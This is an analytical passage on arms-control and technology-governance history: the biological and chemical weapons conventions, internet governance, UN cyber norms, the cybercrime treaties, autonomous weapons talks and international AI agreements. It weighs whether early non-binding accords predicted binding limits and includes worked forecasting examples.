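The Soviet government disagreed about the value of the weapons. Within about two years of signing the convention, it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on turning anthrax, plague and other diseases into weapons. At its height the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised its suspicions in 1980 but had no right under the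 convention to send inspectors. A senior scientist in the programme defected in 1989, and in 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed.

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded the activity it banned. This is stronger evidence against treating signatures as a sign of willingness than an agreement that changed nothing would be. Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections the Americans could not convincingly show that they weren't.

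After these revelations, members of the convention tried to add verification. They began formal negotiations in 1995, and by 2001 the chairman had produced a draft protocol that would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and accept visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that the visits would not catch a determined cheat but could expose commercial secrets and research on defences against biological attack. The talks collapsed, and the convention still has no inspectors.

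### What made a chemical ban possible

The objectors of 1970 were right to expect a long delay, but the Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in January 1993, was far stronger than the treaty on biological weapons. It requires members to destroy their stocks. Its inspectors routinely visit weapons sites and chemical plants, and any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member country. This was a hard agreement. The United States and Russia had to destroy nearly 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents between them, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and the Americans finished only in 2023.

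The promise to keep negotiating doesn't explain well why the talks on a chemical weapons ban succeeded when they did. It took effect with the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 and applied both in the years when talks stalled and in the years when they succeeded. It did give governments that wanted a ban a reason to raise the subject at every review of the convention.

The Iran-Iraq war, which began in 1980, fits the timing much better. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian forces from 1983, and its chemical attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in March 1988 killed up to 5,000 people. Western companies had sold Iraq many of the ingredients. Governments that had thought of chemical weapons mainly as a superpower issue now saw them spreading. In January 1989, 149 countries met in Paris and called for a complete ban.

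The superpowers' attitudes to inspections were changing too. In 1984 the United States proposed short-notice inspections anywhere, which many observers expected the Soviet Union to refuse. In August 1987 the Soviet Union, now led by Mikhail Gorbachev, accepted the principle. The United States then grew more cautious and later argued for limits on access to protect its own secret sites. The end of the Cold War made the later decisions to destroy stocks easier, but it cannot explain the Soviet concession, which came more than two years before the Berlin Wall fell.

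American chemical manufacturers helped design the inspections and let negotiators test them in their plants, because they wanted the public to stop associating them with poison gas. The convention also restricted trade in some chemicals with countries that stayed out, and the industry estimated that it could lose $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not join. As with the Montreal Protocol, this penalty for outsiders gave companies a reason to support the treaty. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect.

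The failed talks on biological weapons help separate these causes. They involved nearly the same governments and began two years after the chemical treaty, when the Cold War was already over, so better relations between the superpowers weren't enough to produce an inspection system. Several other conditions differed between the two negotiations.

| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
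| What a cheat has to hide | Tonnes of chemicals, and the plant that makes them | A small culture that a laboratory can quickly turn into a large one |
| Position of industry | American manufacturers supported inspections | American drug companies feared for their trade secrets |
| Recent use in war | Thousands of deaths in the 1980s | No confirmed large-scale use since the 1940s |
| What a new agreement would add | A ban on possession, with inspections | Inspections only |

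The outcome in the last row is partly a result of separating biological from chemical weapons in 1972. Governments negotiating on chemical weapons could offer each other the destruction of real stocks in return for accepting inspectors. By 1995 nearly every government had promised to have no biological weapons, so a protocol could offer only inspections, which honest members would find burdensome and dishonest ones would resist. If negotiators had kept the two kinds of weapon together, the inspection system they agreed on in 1993 might have covered both. But the world might then have gone twenty years without any ban on possessing biological weapons, and the difficulty of inspecting laboratories might have prevented the chemical ban as well.

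Inspections have not stopped all cheating. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and the threat of American air strikes, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later found that its forces had kept using chemical weapons. Russia vetoed attempts to punish Syria in the Security Council, so in this case verification worked better than enforcement.

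### When it makes sense to divide a problem

Negotiators who settle the easy half first secure its benefits without waiting for the rest. In 1963 that meant ending most fallout, which was worthwhile even if no full ban ever followed. But settling the easy half may reduce support for the hard half. Suppose 60 percent of voters want to end all tests, 45 percent because of fallout and 15 percent because of the arms race. A treaty that removes the fallout would shrink the movement to a quarter of its size, while the weapons laboratories would oppose a full ban as strongly as before. The Vienna Convention didn't carry this risk because it did nothing to stop the damage to the ozone layer, so everyone worried about that damage still had a reason to want limits on CFCs.

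Negotiators can reduce this risk if supporters of the hard half keep something to bargain with. Countries without nuclear weapons had leverage in 1995, when the nuclear powers needed their votes to extend the NPT. After 1972, supporters of a chemical weapons ban had only a promise to negotiate in good faith, with no deadline and no penalty for breaking it. A forecaster should give more weight to an agreement that will expire, or that other parties can refuse to renew, than to one that only promises further talks.

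There is little sign in either case that success with the easy half built the trust needed for the hard half. The Biological Weapons Convention probably helped the Chemical Weapons Convention mainly because it failed. By the late 1980s, American officials strongly suspected that the Soviet Union had violated the biological convention, which they had no way to check, and they insisted that a chemical ban include inspectors.

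## Internet governance: agreed norms and disputed rules

The engineers who built the internet agreed on how the world's computers would connect, and they did so without a treaty, inspectors or penalties. Governments have since spent more than twenty years negotiating over who controls the network, what people may publish on it and what states may do to each other through it. They have agreed on many principles and on two treaties against cybercrime, but they have no global treaty written specifically to limit hacking by governments.

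### A standard that needs no enforcement

For the internet to work, each address must belong to only one network, each domain name must lead to the same place from everywhere, and computers must follow the same protocols, the rules for packaging and delivering data. In the 1980s many European governments, and for a time the US government too, officially favoured a rival set of protocols. Universities and companies mostly chose the internet's protocols anyway, because they worked and already connected more machines, and each new user gave others a stronger reason to join.

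This is a coordination problem, in which no one gains by being the only one to abandon the common rule. Suppose a connection to the rest of the world is worth 10 to a country, and a system of its own design is worth 2. The country would give up 10 to gain 2 if it left the common system, so it stays even if no one threatens it. The arrangement also needs little checking, because when a network departs from the standard, its operators soon notice that its messages don't arrive.

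Cyberattacks create the opposite incentive. Suppose two countries each get 10 points if they stay out of each other's power grids. If only one secretly plants malicious code in its rival's grid, it gets 12 and the rival gets 3. If both plant code, each gets 5. Each country therefore does better by planting code, whatever its rival does, and the victim may not find the code for years.

Governments disagree about content because they want different things. American law protects speech that China and Russia ban. The Chinese government blocks thousands of foreign websites, even though Chinese networks use the same addresses and protocols as everyone else's. Surveillance is also compatible with shared protocols, which deliver an email equally well whether or not a government copies it on the way. Engineers and companies wrote most of the standards, in bodies where governments had no special vote,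 so the success of those standards is weak evidence of what governments would accept from each other.

### Who should run the directory

Everyone wanted a single directory of names and addresses, but governments disagreed about who should oversee it. From 1998 ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, ran it under the oversight of the US Department of Commerce. Other governments challenged this arrangement at the World Summit on the Information Society, which met in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. In 2005 a UN working group, WGIG, recommended that no single government should have a "pre-eminent role". Updegrove (2005), in *WSIS, ICANN and the Future of the Internet*, considered the dispute a diversion from the summit's more important work of bringing poorer countries online.

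The compromise, the Tunis Agenda, left US oversight in place and created an annual Internet Governance Forum where governments, companies, engineers and campaigners could discuss almost any policy question. According to the text kept by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the forum would have "no oversight function" and its process would be non-binding. Governments could easily agree to the forum because it didn't change who had control.

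Those who wanted more were promised "enhanced cooperation", a process that would let governments make internet policy on an equal footing. It was supposed to start by March 2006. Two UN working groups later tried to settle what the phrase meant, but both ended without agreed recommendations, the second in 2018.

The United States did give up its oversight of ICANN in 2016. It had planned since the 1990s to hand the role to the private sector eventually, and Edward Snowden's disclosures of American surveillance in 2013 had made its special position harder to defend. It refused any plan that would put other governments in charge. The forum may have helped a little by giving the engineers, companies and campaigners who designed the new arrangement years of practice working together.

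In December 2025 the UN General Assembly finished a twenty-year review of the summit. Internet Society's *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF* reports that the outcome made the forum a permanent part of the UN. Even this agreement was hard to reach. Afnic, which runs France's .fr domain, describes objections to several dozen paragraphs and a compromise draft that failed days before the deadline. The Assembly's president had to intervene before governments adopted the text by consensus on 17 December. The forum still can't make binding decisions, and the next high-level review is in 2035.

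### The same words in Tunis and Dubai

In December 2012, governments met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty on how phone and data networks connect across borders. The head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) had promised that they would decide by consensus without voting.

Two of the most disputed passages covered matters governments had already agreed on in Tunis. One was a call for states to try to prevent "unsolicited bulk electronic communications", or spam. Governments had resolved in the Tunis Agenda to "deal effectively" with spam, and nobody had walked out. But a government that blocks bulk messages has to decide which ones are unwanted, and No Jitter reports that the United States, Britain and Canada feared this would become a licence for censorship.

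The other passage, in a non-binding resolution attached to the treaty, stated that "all governments should have an equal role and responsibility" for international internet governance, repeating the Tunis Agenda almost word for word. Late one night the chairman asked for a sense of the room and declared the resolution adopted, and delegates then argued about whether they had just voted. They also disagreed about whether the treaty should cover private companies as well as public bodies, according to Access Now, a digital rights group that attended.

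A formal vote on countries' right of access to international networks then ended the talks. IP-Watch's *WCIT split after split vote on internet governance resolution* (2012) reports that 89 of the 144 eligible delegations signed the treaty. Russia and China signed, while the United States, the EU countries and Japan refused, as did Kenya, Costa Rica and Colombia. Countries that refused could keep the 1988 rules if they were already bound by them.

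The sentence about equal roles was harmless in Tunis because the forum created there could not act on it. In Dubai it accompanied a treaty made by the ITU, which gives every government one vote. Some governments wanted to move control of the internet to it. A forecaster relying on the earlier consensus would have missed this difference. She could have learned more from the US House of Representatives, which voted 397 to 0 during the conference for a resolution opposing government control of the internet through the UN.

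### Eleven norms for state hacking

Talks on what states may do to each other online took place mostly in small UN groups of government experts, the first of which began work in 2004. In 2015 a group from twenty countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven norms of responsible behaviour. Most concern cooperation or a state's care for its own systems, such as reporting software flaws. Only three describe things a state should not do: damage another country's critical infrastructure, knowingly let others use its territory for unlawful attacks, or harm another country's computer emergency response teams.

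The norms were voluntary, and the experts worded them so that they added little to existing law. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) states that norms do not seek to prohibit anything "otherwise consistent with international law". The norm on infrastructure covers only attacks that already violate a state's legal obligations. In December 2015, the General Assembly unanimously called on all states to be guided by the report, according to the Cyber Policy Portal.

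The experts expected to build on this, and they proposed a new group for 2016 and wrote that states could develop additional norms over time. Talks in the new group, which had 25 countries, broke down in June 2017. CFR's *The Year in Review* (2017) describes two explanations that were circulating. One was that the experts had agreed on about 95 percent of the text until Cuba refused at the last moment, and the other was that they had disagreed too much from the start.

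The remaining 5 percent included what a victim state may do in response to a cyberattack. Western governments wanted the report to state that the right of self-defence and the law on countermeasures apply to cyberattacks, and to refer explicitly to the laws of war. Countermeasures are acts that would be illegal if they were not a response to another state's illegal act, such as hacking back to stop an intrusion. Cuba objected, and Russia and China reportedly did too. The 2015 group had avoided the same argument by noting vaguely that states may take measures "as recognized in the Charter" of the UN.

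Cuba argued that the new text would treat hacking as equivalent to armed attack and make war in cyberspace seem legitimate. Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017) rejects this because laws that restrain fighting have never implied approval of a war, and it considers the objections political. It also suggests a practical motive, since a government that cannot reliably trace attacks gains less from a right to respond to them, and one that launches many attacks may prefer its victims to doubt that they have that right. Whatever the motive, governments that had accepted rules of conduct could not agree on what should happen to a state that broke them, and without a penalty, states are still tempted to cheat.

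Consensus returned in 2021, both in a new expert group and in a parallel body open to every UN member. The experts added guidance on each norm and largely kept the 2015 wording on self-defence. To address Cuba's concern, they wrote that recalling the principles of the laws of war does not legitimise conflict. In July 2025 governments agreed, again by consensus, to make the talks permanent. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, welcomed this but judged that technology and great-power rivalry had outpaced the work on norms.

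The permanent body, the Global Mechanism, has started slowly. Its organisational session in March 2026 ended without agreement on an agenda or on who would lead its working groups, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), a Russian account from namib.online, reports that Russia pressed for legally binding agreements at the first full session in July. The working groups first meet from 7 to 11 December. Global Partners Digital (2026) warns that the mechanism could stall if its members read the consensus rule as requiring unanimity.

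### Whether states kept the norms

A Russian expert helped to write the norm against attacking infrastructure, which the General Assembly endorsed with the other norms on 23 December 2015. That day, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. Four days after the 2017 talks failed, a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused damage that the White House put at $10 billion. American prosecutors later charged officers of Russian military intelligence with both attacks.

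Alexander Seger, who ran the Council of Europe's work on cybercrime for many years, lists many more cases in Just Security and argues that Russia tolerates criminal gangs as long as they choose foreign targets. If he is right, Russia has also broken the norm on the use of its territory. Other members of the 2015 group face accusations too. Iran blamed the United States and Israel for a 2021 attack that disabled petrol stations across the country. In 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had hidden in US energy and water systems, apparently so that they could disrupt them in a crisis. China denied it, and the norm forbids damaging such systems but does not clearly forbid preparing to do so.

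A list of attacks leaves out those that governments decided against, which nobody can count. The norms may also have made it easier for governments to accuse each other publicly, which a growing number now do. But no UN body decides whether an accusation is true, and the states behind the best-documented attacks have stayed in the talks and joined each new consensus.

Suppose that in early 2015 a forecaster saw a 5 percent chance of a binding limit on state cyberattacks within ten years. If she thought the experts were 60 percent likely to agree on norms if such a limit was coming, and 50 percent likely if it was not, their agreement should have raised her estimate to about 6 percent. The 2017 talks were a better test because they dealt with the response to violations. If she thought those talks were 30 percent likely to fail if a limit was coming, and 70 percent likely if it was not, their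 failure should have lowered her estimate to below 3 percent. The 2021 consensus should have changed her estimate very little, because it left the disputed part of the law unsettled.

### How Europe's recommendations became a treaty

States did make binding rules on computer crime, and earlier non-binding agreements helped in the first case. The Council of Europe, Europe's main human-rights organisation, recommended a list of computer offences to its members in 1989 and a set of police powers in 1995. The report attached to the 1989 recommendation already concluded that a treaty would be needed. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), the organisation's crime committee decided in 1996 that the 1989 recommendation had brought national laws closer together but that only a binding agreement would be effective enough.

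Negotiations began in 1997 and included the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa. The Convention on Cybercrime opened for signature in Budapest in November 2001. It obliges members to outlaw offences such as hacking and computer fraud, give their police powers to secure electronic evidence, and help with each other's investigations. Kenneth Harris, an American negotiator, recalls in the anniversary edition of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* that the recommendations became the basis for most of the treaty's articles. This fits the causal version well, because the early agreements produced a text that identifiable people used.

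The rules suited the governments that made them, though. Every government wants to catch people who hack its banks and needs evidence held abroad to do so, and others can refuse to help a government that doesn't help them. By the end of 2021 more than 125 states had laws broadly in line with the convention, but only 66 had joined. Some of the others probably copied it, which shows influence, but they had no obligation to, so the treaty's depth may be modest.

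Harris also credits the convention's success to the drafters' decision to leave out hate speech and any broad right for police to search computers in another country without permission. Negotiators later found a narrower way to speed up access to evidence, in a protocol that lets investigators request some data directly from companies abroad. It opened for signature in 2022 and needs five ratifications to take effect. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) shows that by June the protocol had four, while the convention had grown to 82 parties.

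### A UN treaty that began with a split vote

Russia helped to prepare the Budapest Convention but never signed it, and campaigned for years for a UN treaty to replace it. A UN expert group studied the idea from 2011 to 2021 without agreeing that the world needed one. In December 2019, before the group had finished, Russia took a resolution to the General Assembly, which voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to open negotiations. The United States and the EU countries voted against.

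After losing, they joined the talks and shaped the result. Russia wanted the treaty to cover extremism and "subversive" activity, which critics feared would help governments prosecute dissidents across borders. Negotiators rejected most of Russia's proposals, and Seger finds that they took the core of the text from the Budapest Convention. His own career was closely tied to that convention, but Fidler (2025), in *Procedure as Substance in the UN Cybercrime Convention*, also considers the two treaties similar in substance. The Assembly adopted the UN convention without a vote on 24 December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi ten months later.

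Consensus on the eleven norms explains little about this treaty, and there was no general consensus on cybercrime when the negotiations began. Agreement was possible because the Budapest Convention, which was already binding, had supplied a tested text, and because Western governments feared what Russia and its allies would write without them.

The treaty is not yet in force. It needs 40 ratifications, and Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counts three, along with 96 signatures. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. India and Indonesia, neither of which belongs to the Budapest Convention, signed in September 2026. Russia plans to ratify with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. The United States has not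 signed, and its absence would greatly reduce the treaty's value because American companies hold most of the data that foreign police want.

*From Budapest to Hanoi* (Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025) sets out the main criticisms. Human-rights groups doubt that the safeguards will restrain governments that apply them through their own courts. Technology companies worry that the rules on corporate liability do not expressly require criminal intent, so a prosecutor might treat ordinary content moderation as interference with data. Many governments, however, consider the safeguards at least as strong as those in the Budapest Convention, and the safeguards go beyond those in earlier UN crime treaties.

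Both conventions require states to act against criminals, but neither gives a government a new duty to restrain its own military or intelligence services. Russia did not need a treaty to prosecute the gangs on its territory.

Negotiators reached agreement on the UN cybercrime convention partly by promising to discuss more offences later, and governments have begun to submit proposals. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that China wants to outlaw the deliberate spread of false information with AI. Russia's proposed offences include extremism, some statements about history and the criminal use of AI. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want proof of a gap in existing law before they accept any new offence. In January 2026, governments also failed to agree on how far outside groups may take part in the convention's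 meetings.

They will meet in January 2027 to consider whether to negotiate a protocol. The Budapest Convention is a precedent for what might happen if they do. Its drafters could not agree on a ban on racist propaganda, so they put one in an optional protocol that opened for signature in 2003. By 2026, fewer than half of the convention's parties had joined the protocol, and the United States had not signed it.

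## Autonomous weapons: from guiding principles to treaty talks

Autonomous weapons are the longest test so far of whether agreed AI principles lead to binding limits. Governments began discussing these weapons at the UN in 2014 and endorsed eleven principles in 2019. In November 2026 they failed to agree to negotiate a treaty, but agreed to write a text and decide later whether it would be binding.

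The expert group that runs the talks gives its working definition in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). The definition covers any combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention. It includes a drone that patrols an area for hours and strikes any vehicle resembling a tank, but not one whose pilot picks each target on a screen. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference papers, the version agreed in September 2026 leaves out attacks where a person decides on the specific target and the timing. A homing missile fired at a chosen ship would therefore not count.

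### A forum where any member can say no

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. Its rules are in protocols, each covering one kind of weapon. The Swiss Mission in Geneva lists five, including ones on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty often cite the 1995 laser protocol because governments banned those weapons before any army had used them in war, though few armed forces had plans that depended on them.

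The convention's 128 members decide by consensus. This rule helped bring in the main military powers, which were willing to discuss their own weapons only where other countries could not outvote them. A protocol binds only the countries that join it, so Russia could stay out of a new one, but it can also block the others from negotiating one within the convention. If five reluctant powers each had a 60 percent chance of accepting a binding text and decided independently, the chance of all five accepting it would be about 8 percent.

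### What the eleven principles asked for

After three years of informal meetings, members set up the formal expert group in 2016, and in November 2019 they endorsed its eleven guiding principles. Most cost the military powers nothing:

- **Existing duties.** International humanitarian law, the law that protects civilians and limits how armies fight, applies fully to autonomous weapons. Humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, commanders must be accountable, and states must check whether a new weapon is legal, as existing law requires.
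- **Ordinary precautions.** Developers should assess risks and consider how to keep weapons safe from hackers and terrorists. Any competent army would want to do this anyway.
- **Protection for developers.** New policies should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology, and governments should consider how autonomy could help armies obey the law.

Under another principle, the machines should not be described as if they were human, and another recognized the CCW as an appropriate place to deal with the subject. Only the principle on "human-machine interaction" might have required governments to give something up, because a strict rule on human control would exclude some weapons. But the text allowed this interaction to take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, so a government could argue that careful design and testing were enough.

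Supporters of a ban expected more to follow. Heiko Maas, then Germany's foreign minister, presented the principles as an important step towards outlawing fully autonomous weapons worldwide. In October 2023, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged governments to finish negotiating a binding treaty by the end of 2026, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*.

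### Seven years of drafting and voting

The expert group's instructions show progress. In 2021, members asked it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (GGE on LAWS, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes how the Dutch chair then produced successive drafts, known as the rolling text. Automated Decision Research, which has links to the campaign for a treaty, counted 42 states willing to negotiate on the basis of that text in September 2025 and more than 70 a year later.

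Meanwhile, supporters took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution. Its disarmament committee has passed one on autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the experts' draft, with a view to negotiations |
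| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations among the CCW's members |

The most important change, which the totals don't show, was in the American vote. The United States voted for the resolutions in 2023 and 2024, under President Biden, and against those in 2025 and 2026, under President Trump. Suppose that before the 2025 vote a forecaster saw a 20 percent chance that the CCW would agree to negotiate a treaty in 2026. Suppose she also thought the United States was 20 percent likely to vote no if such an agreement was coming and 60 percent likely to vote no if it wasn't. The no vote should then have lowered her estimate to about 8 percent. The United States had endorsed the guiding principles during Trump's first term, so accepting the principles was a poor guide to a position on a treaty, even for the same president.

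The United States now wants a non-binding text. In a paper submitted before the 2026 conference, it argued that governments could update such a text easily as technology changed, that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia has opposed all four resolutions and says existing law is sufficient.

China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons since 2018, but its definition covers only weapons that nobody can stop once they have started and that can learn to act in ways their makers did not expect. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so a ban would require little of China. China abstained in 2023 and again in 2026. India voted against the 2023 resolution because it wanted to keep the subject in the CCW, and it has called a binding treaty premature. India was not among the five opponents in 2026, which were the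 United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus.

Most supporters of a treaty want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ICRC would ban those whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people, and it would limit where and for how long armies can use the others.

### The November 2026 review conference

By March the expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, thought governments would not realistically meet Guterres's deadline, according to a Reuters story in ThePrint. The ICRC (2026) was more hopeful in June. It noted that a detailed draft already existed and urged members to use their November review conference in Geneva to start negotiating a protocol.

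On 4 September the expert group adopted its final report by consensus. The report calls on states to keep autonomous weapons under responsible human command, place appropriate limits on targets, duration and area, and make it possible to deactivate the weapons where feasible. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report understated the progress governments had made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. The ICRC noted that the report contained no agreed bans. A ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but did not make it into the final text.

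The conference opened on 16 November with several rival plans for what the expert group should do next, which 日本時事新聞 compares.

| Plan | Product | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
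| Slower protocol plan | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| What members adopted | A text of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

In *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, Farge (2026) reported for Reuters that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and members never adopted an agenda.

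*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the last night. Its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty. The slower plan for a protocol had majority support early in the week. By Friday afternoon it had become a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. Later versions mixed binding and non-binding provisions. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still instructed the group to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by 3:30.

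The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, confirmed part of this account. In AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), he said that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and members had settled on "elaborate".

Under the decision, the expert group will write an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. The decision did not authorise treaty negotiations. The group must agree on its recommendation by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block it. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could take a more pessimistic view. One diplomat from a country that wanted a treaty told Farge that the outcome was "disappointing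 but could have been much worse".

### Groundwork or a way to appear active?

The 2019 principles may have laid the basis for the draft. The September report closely repeats some of their content, including the rule that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. It also adds practical measures that the principles lacked, such as limits on where and for how long a weapon operates. The drafters' use of text that governments had already accepted is some evidence that easy agreements help produce hard ones. However, the eleven principles did not ban any weapon, and governments still cannot agree on bans.

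A General Assembly vote may also have helped to start the drafting. CCW members asked for elements of an instrument in mid-November 2023, about two weeks after the Assembly's committee passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons. The vote gave governments that preferred the CCW a new reason to show that it could produce something, since supporters of a treaty might otherwise take the subject elsewhere. The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it.

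Critics think the principles and the long talks let governments appear to act while armies went ahead with autonomous weapons. UN investigators reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones that could attack without contact with an operator. In 2023 the Pentagon announced a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. ABC News cites activists who say that armies have used drones that choose their own targets in some conflicts, but not yet on a large scale.

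The principles probably did little to cause this. Russia and Ukraine have a strong military reason to make drones more autonomous, because jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot. The principles also did not satisfy the people who wanted a treaty, and the number of those people has grown. Like the Vienna Convention, the principles left campaigners with a reason to continue.

The critics have stronger evidence for their claims about how governments have used the principles in argument. According to the United Nations record of the 2023 debate, a delegation opposing the first resolution cited the eleven principles as confirmation that the expert group was the "only and best forum". Supporters of a treaty had agreed in 2019 that the CCW was an appropriate place for the subject, and an opponent was now using that agreement to keep the subject there, where any member could block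 progress. The principle that existing law applies fully is similarly useful to governments that want no new law, even though it doesn't establish that existing law is enough.

The principles therefore helped to produce a text but gave little indication of whether the military powers would accept limits. Similarly, in November 2026 Trump and Xi agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but the American delegation in Geneva opposed negotiating a binding rule that same month.

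### A treaty without the main producers

Countries that want a ban could negotiate it outside the CCW, as they did with anti-personnel landmines. In May 1996 the CCW's members adopted tighter rules on mines but no ban. Canada then invited willing governments to sign one by the end of 1997. At the final talks in Oslo, a two-thirds majority could settle disputes, so the United States could not force the others to accept an exception for its mines in Korea, and it withdrew. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty, only 19 months after the CCW agreement, which had helped mainly because its weakness disappointed people.

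The Mine Ban Treaty has achieved a lot even though the United States, Russia, China and India never joined. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in mines has almost stopped. Recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, before new wars pushed them up again.

A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could set a common definition, stop its members from buying the worst systems and discourage companies that sell to them. But leaving out the major powers would weaken it more than it weakened the landmine treaty. Many countries that had suffered from mines or laid them were willing to join that treaty, and most large armies could fight without mines. The countries developing the most advanced autonomous weapons see them as important to future wars. Compliance would also be harder to check, because a software update might turn a remotely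 piloted drone into an autonomous one, whereas inspectors can watch a country destroy its mines.

Countries with hostile neighbours would have the most to fear from joining. 日本時事新聞 points out that a protocol without Russia, China and North Korea would restrict Japan's weapons but leave theirs unregulated. The landmine treaty now faces this problem in Europe. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to withdraw because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined. That July, Ukraine announced it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty does not let a country at war leave until the fighting ends.

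## International AI agreements and limits on computing power

In May 2023, three leaders of OpenAI proposed an international body to inspect the most powerful AI projects and track the compute they used. Their model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The next month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he favoured such an agency. Governments have since agreed on many texts about AI, but none limits how much compute anyone may use.

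### Six texts in seven years

Forty-two countries adopted the OECD's AI principles in May 2019 and agreed to promote AI that is transparent, secure and accountable. A month later the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's. President Trump's first administration supported both. Most of the later agreements came from a series of AI summits that Britain began in 2023.

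| Agreement | Who accepted it | Most definite duty |
|---|---|---|
| OECD principles, May 2019 | 42 countries, with 47 adherents today | Promote the principles in national policy |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Support joint research on risks and meet again |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish limits on risk, and stop work on a model that would exceed them |
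| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the United States and Britain | Continue talking |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 86 countries | None, though it highlights voluntary projects |
| Carolina Principles, September 2026 | The G20 | Fund research, and help companies to sell and use the results |

At Bletchley Park, the United States and China both acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident, but they committed only to research and more meetings. That acknowledgment may be the most useful statement in the six texts for a future cap on computing power, because governments are unlikely to limit something they don't consider dangerous.

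The Seoul commitments went furthest, but they applied only to companies. Each company promised to define the risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Each company sets its own limit and judges whether it has reached it, so it can keep its promise by choosing a limit it never expects to reach. Countries similarly choose their own climate targets under the Paris Agreement. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published a policy on these AI risks, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

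At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work with companies to identify which capabilities and levels of risk were too dangerous, and aimed to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris. The Paris statement contained no such thresholds, though about twice as many countries signed it as had signed at Bletchley. A forecaster who counted signatures would have missed that governments had let the task closest to a real limit lapse.

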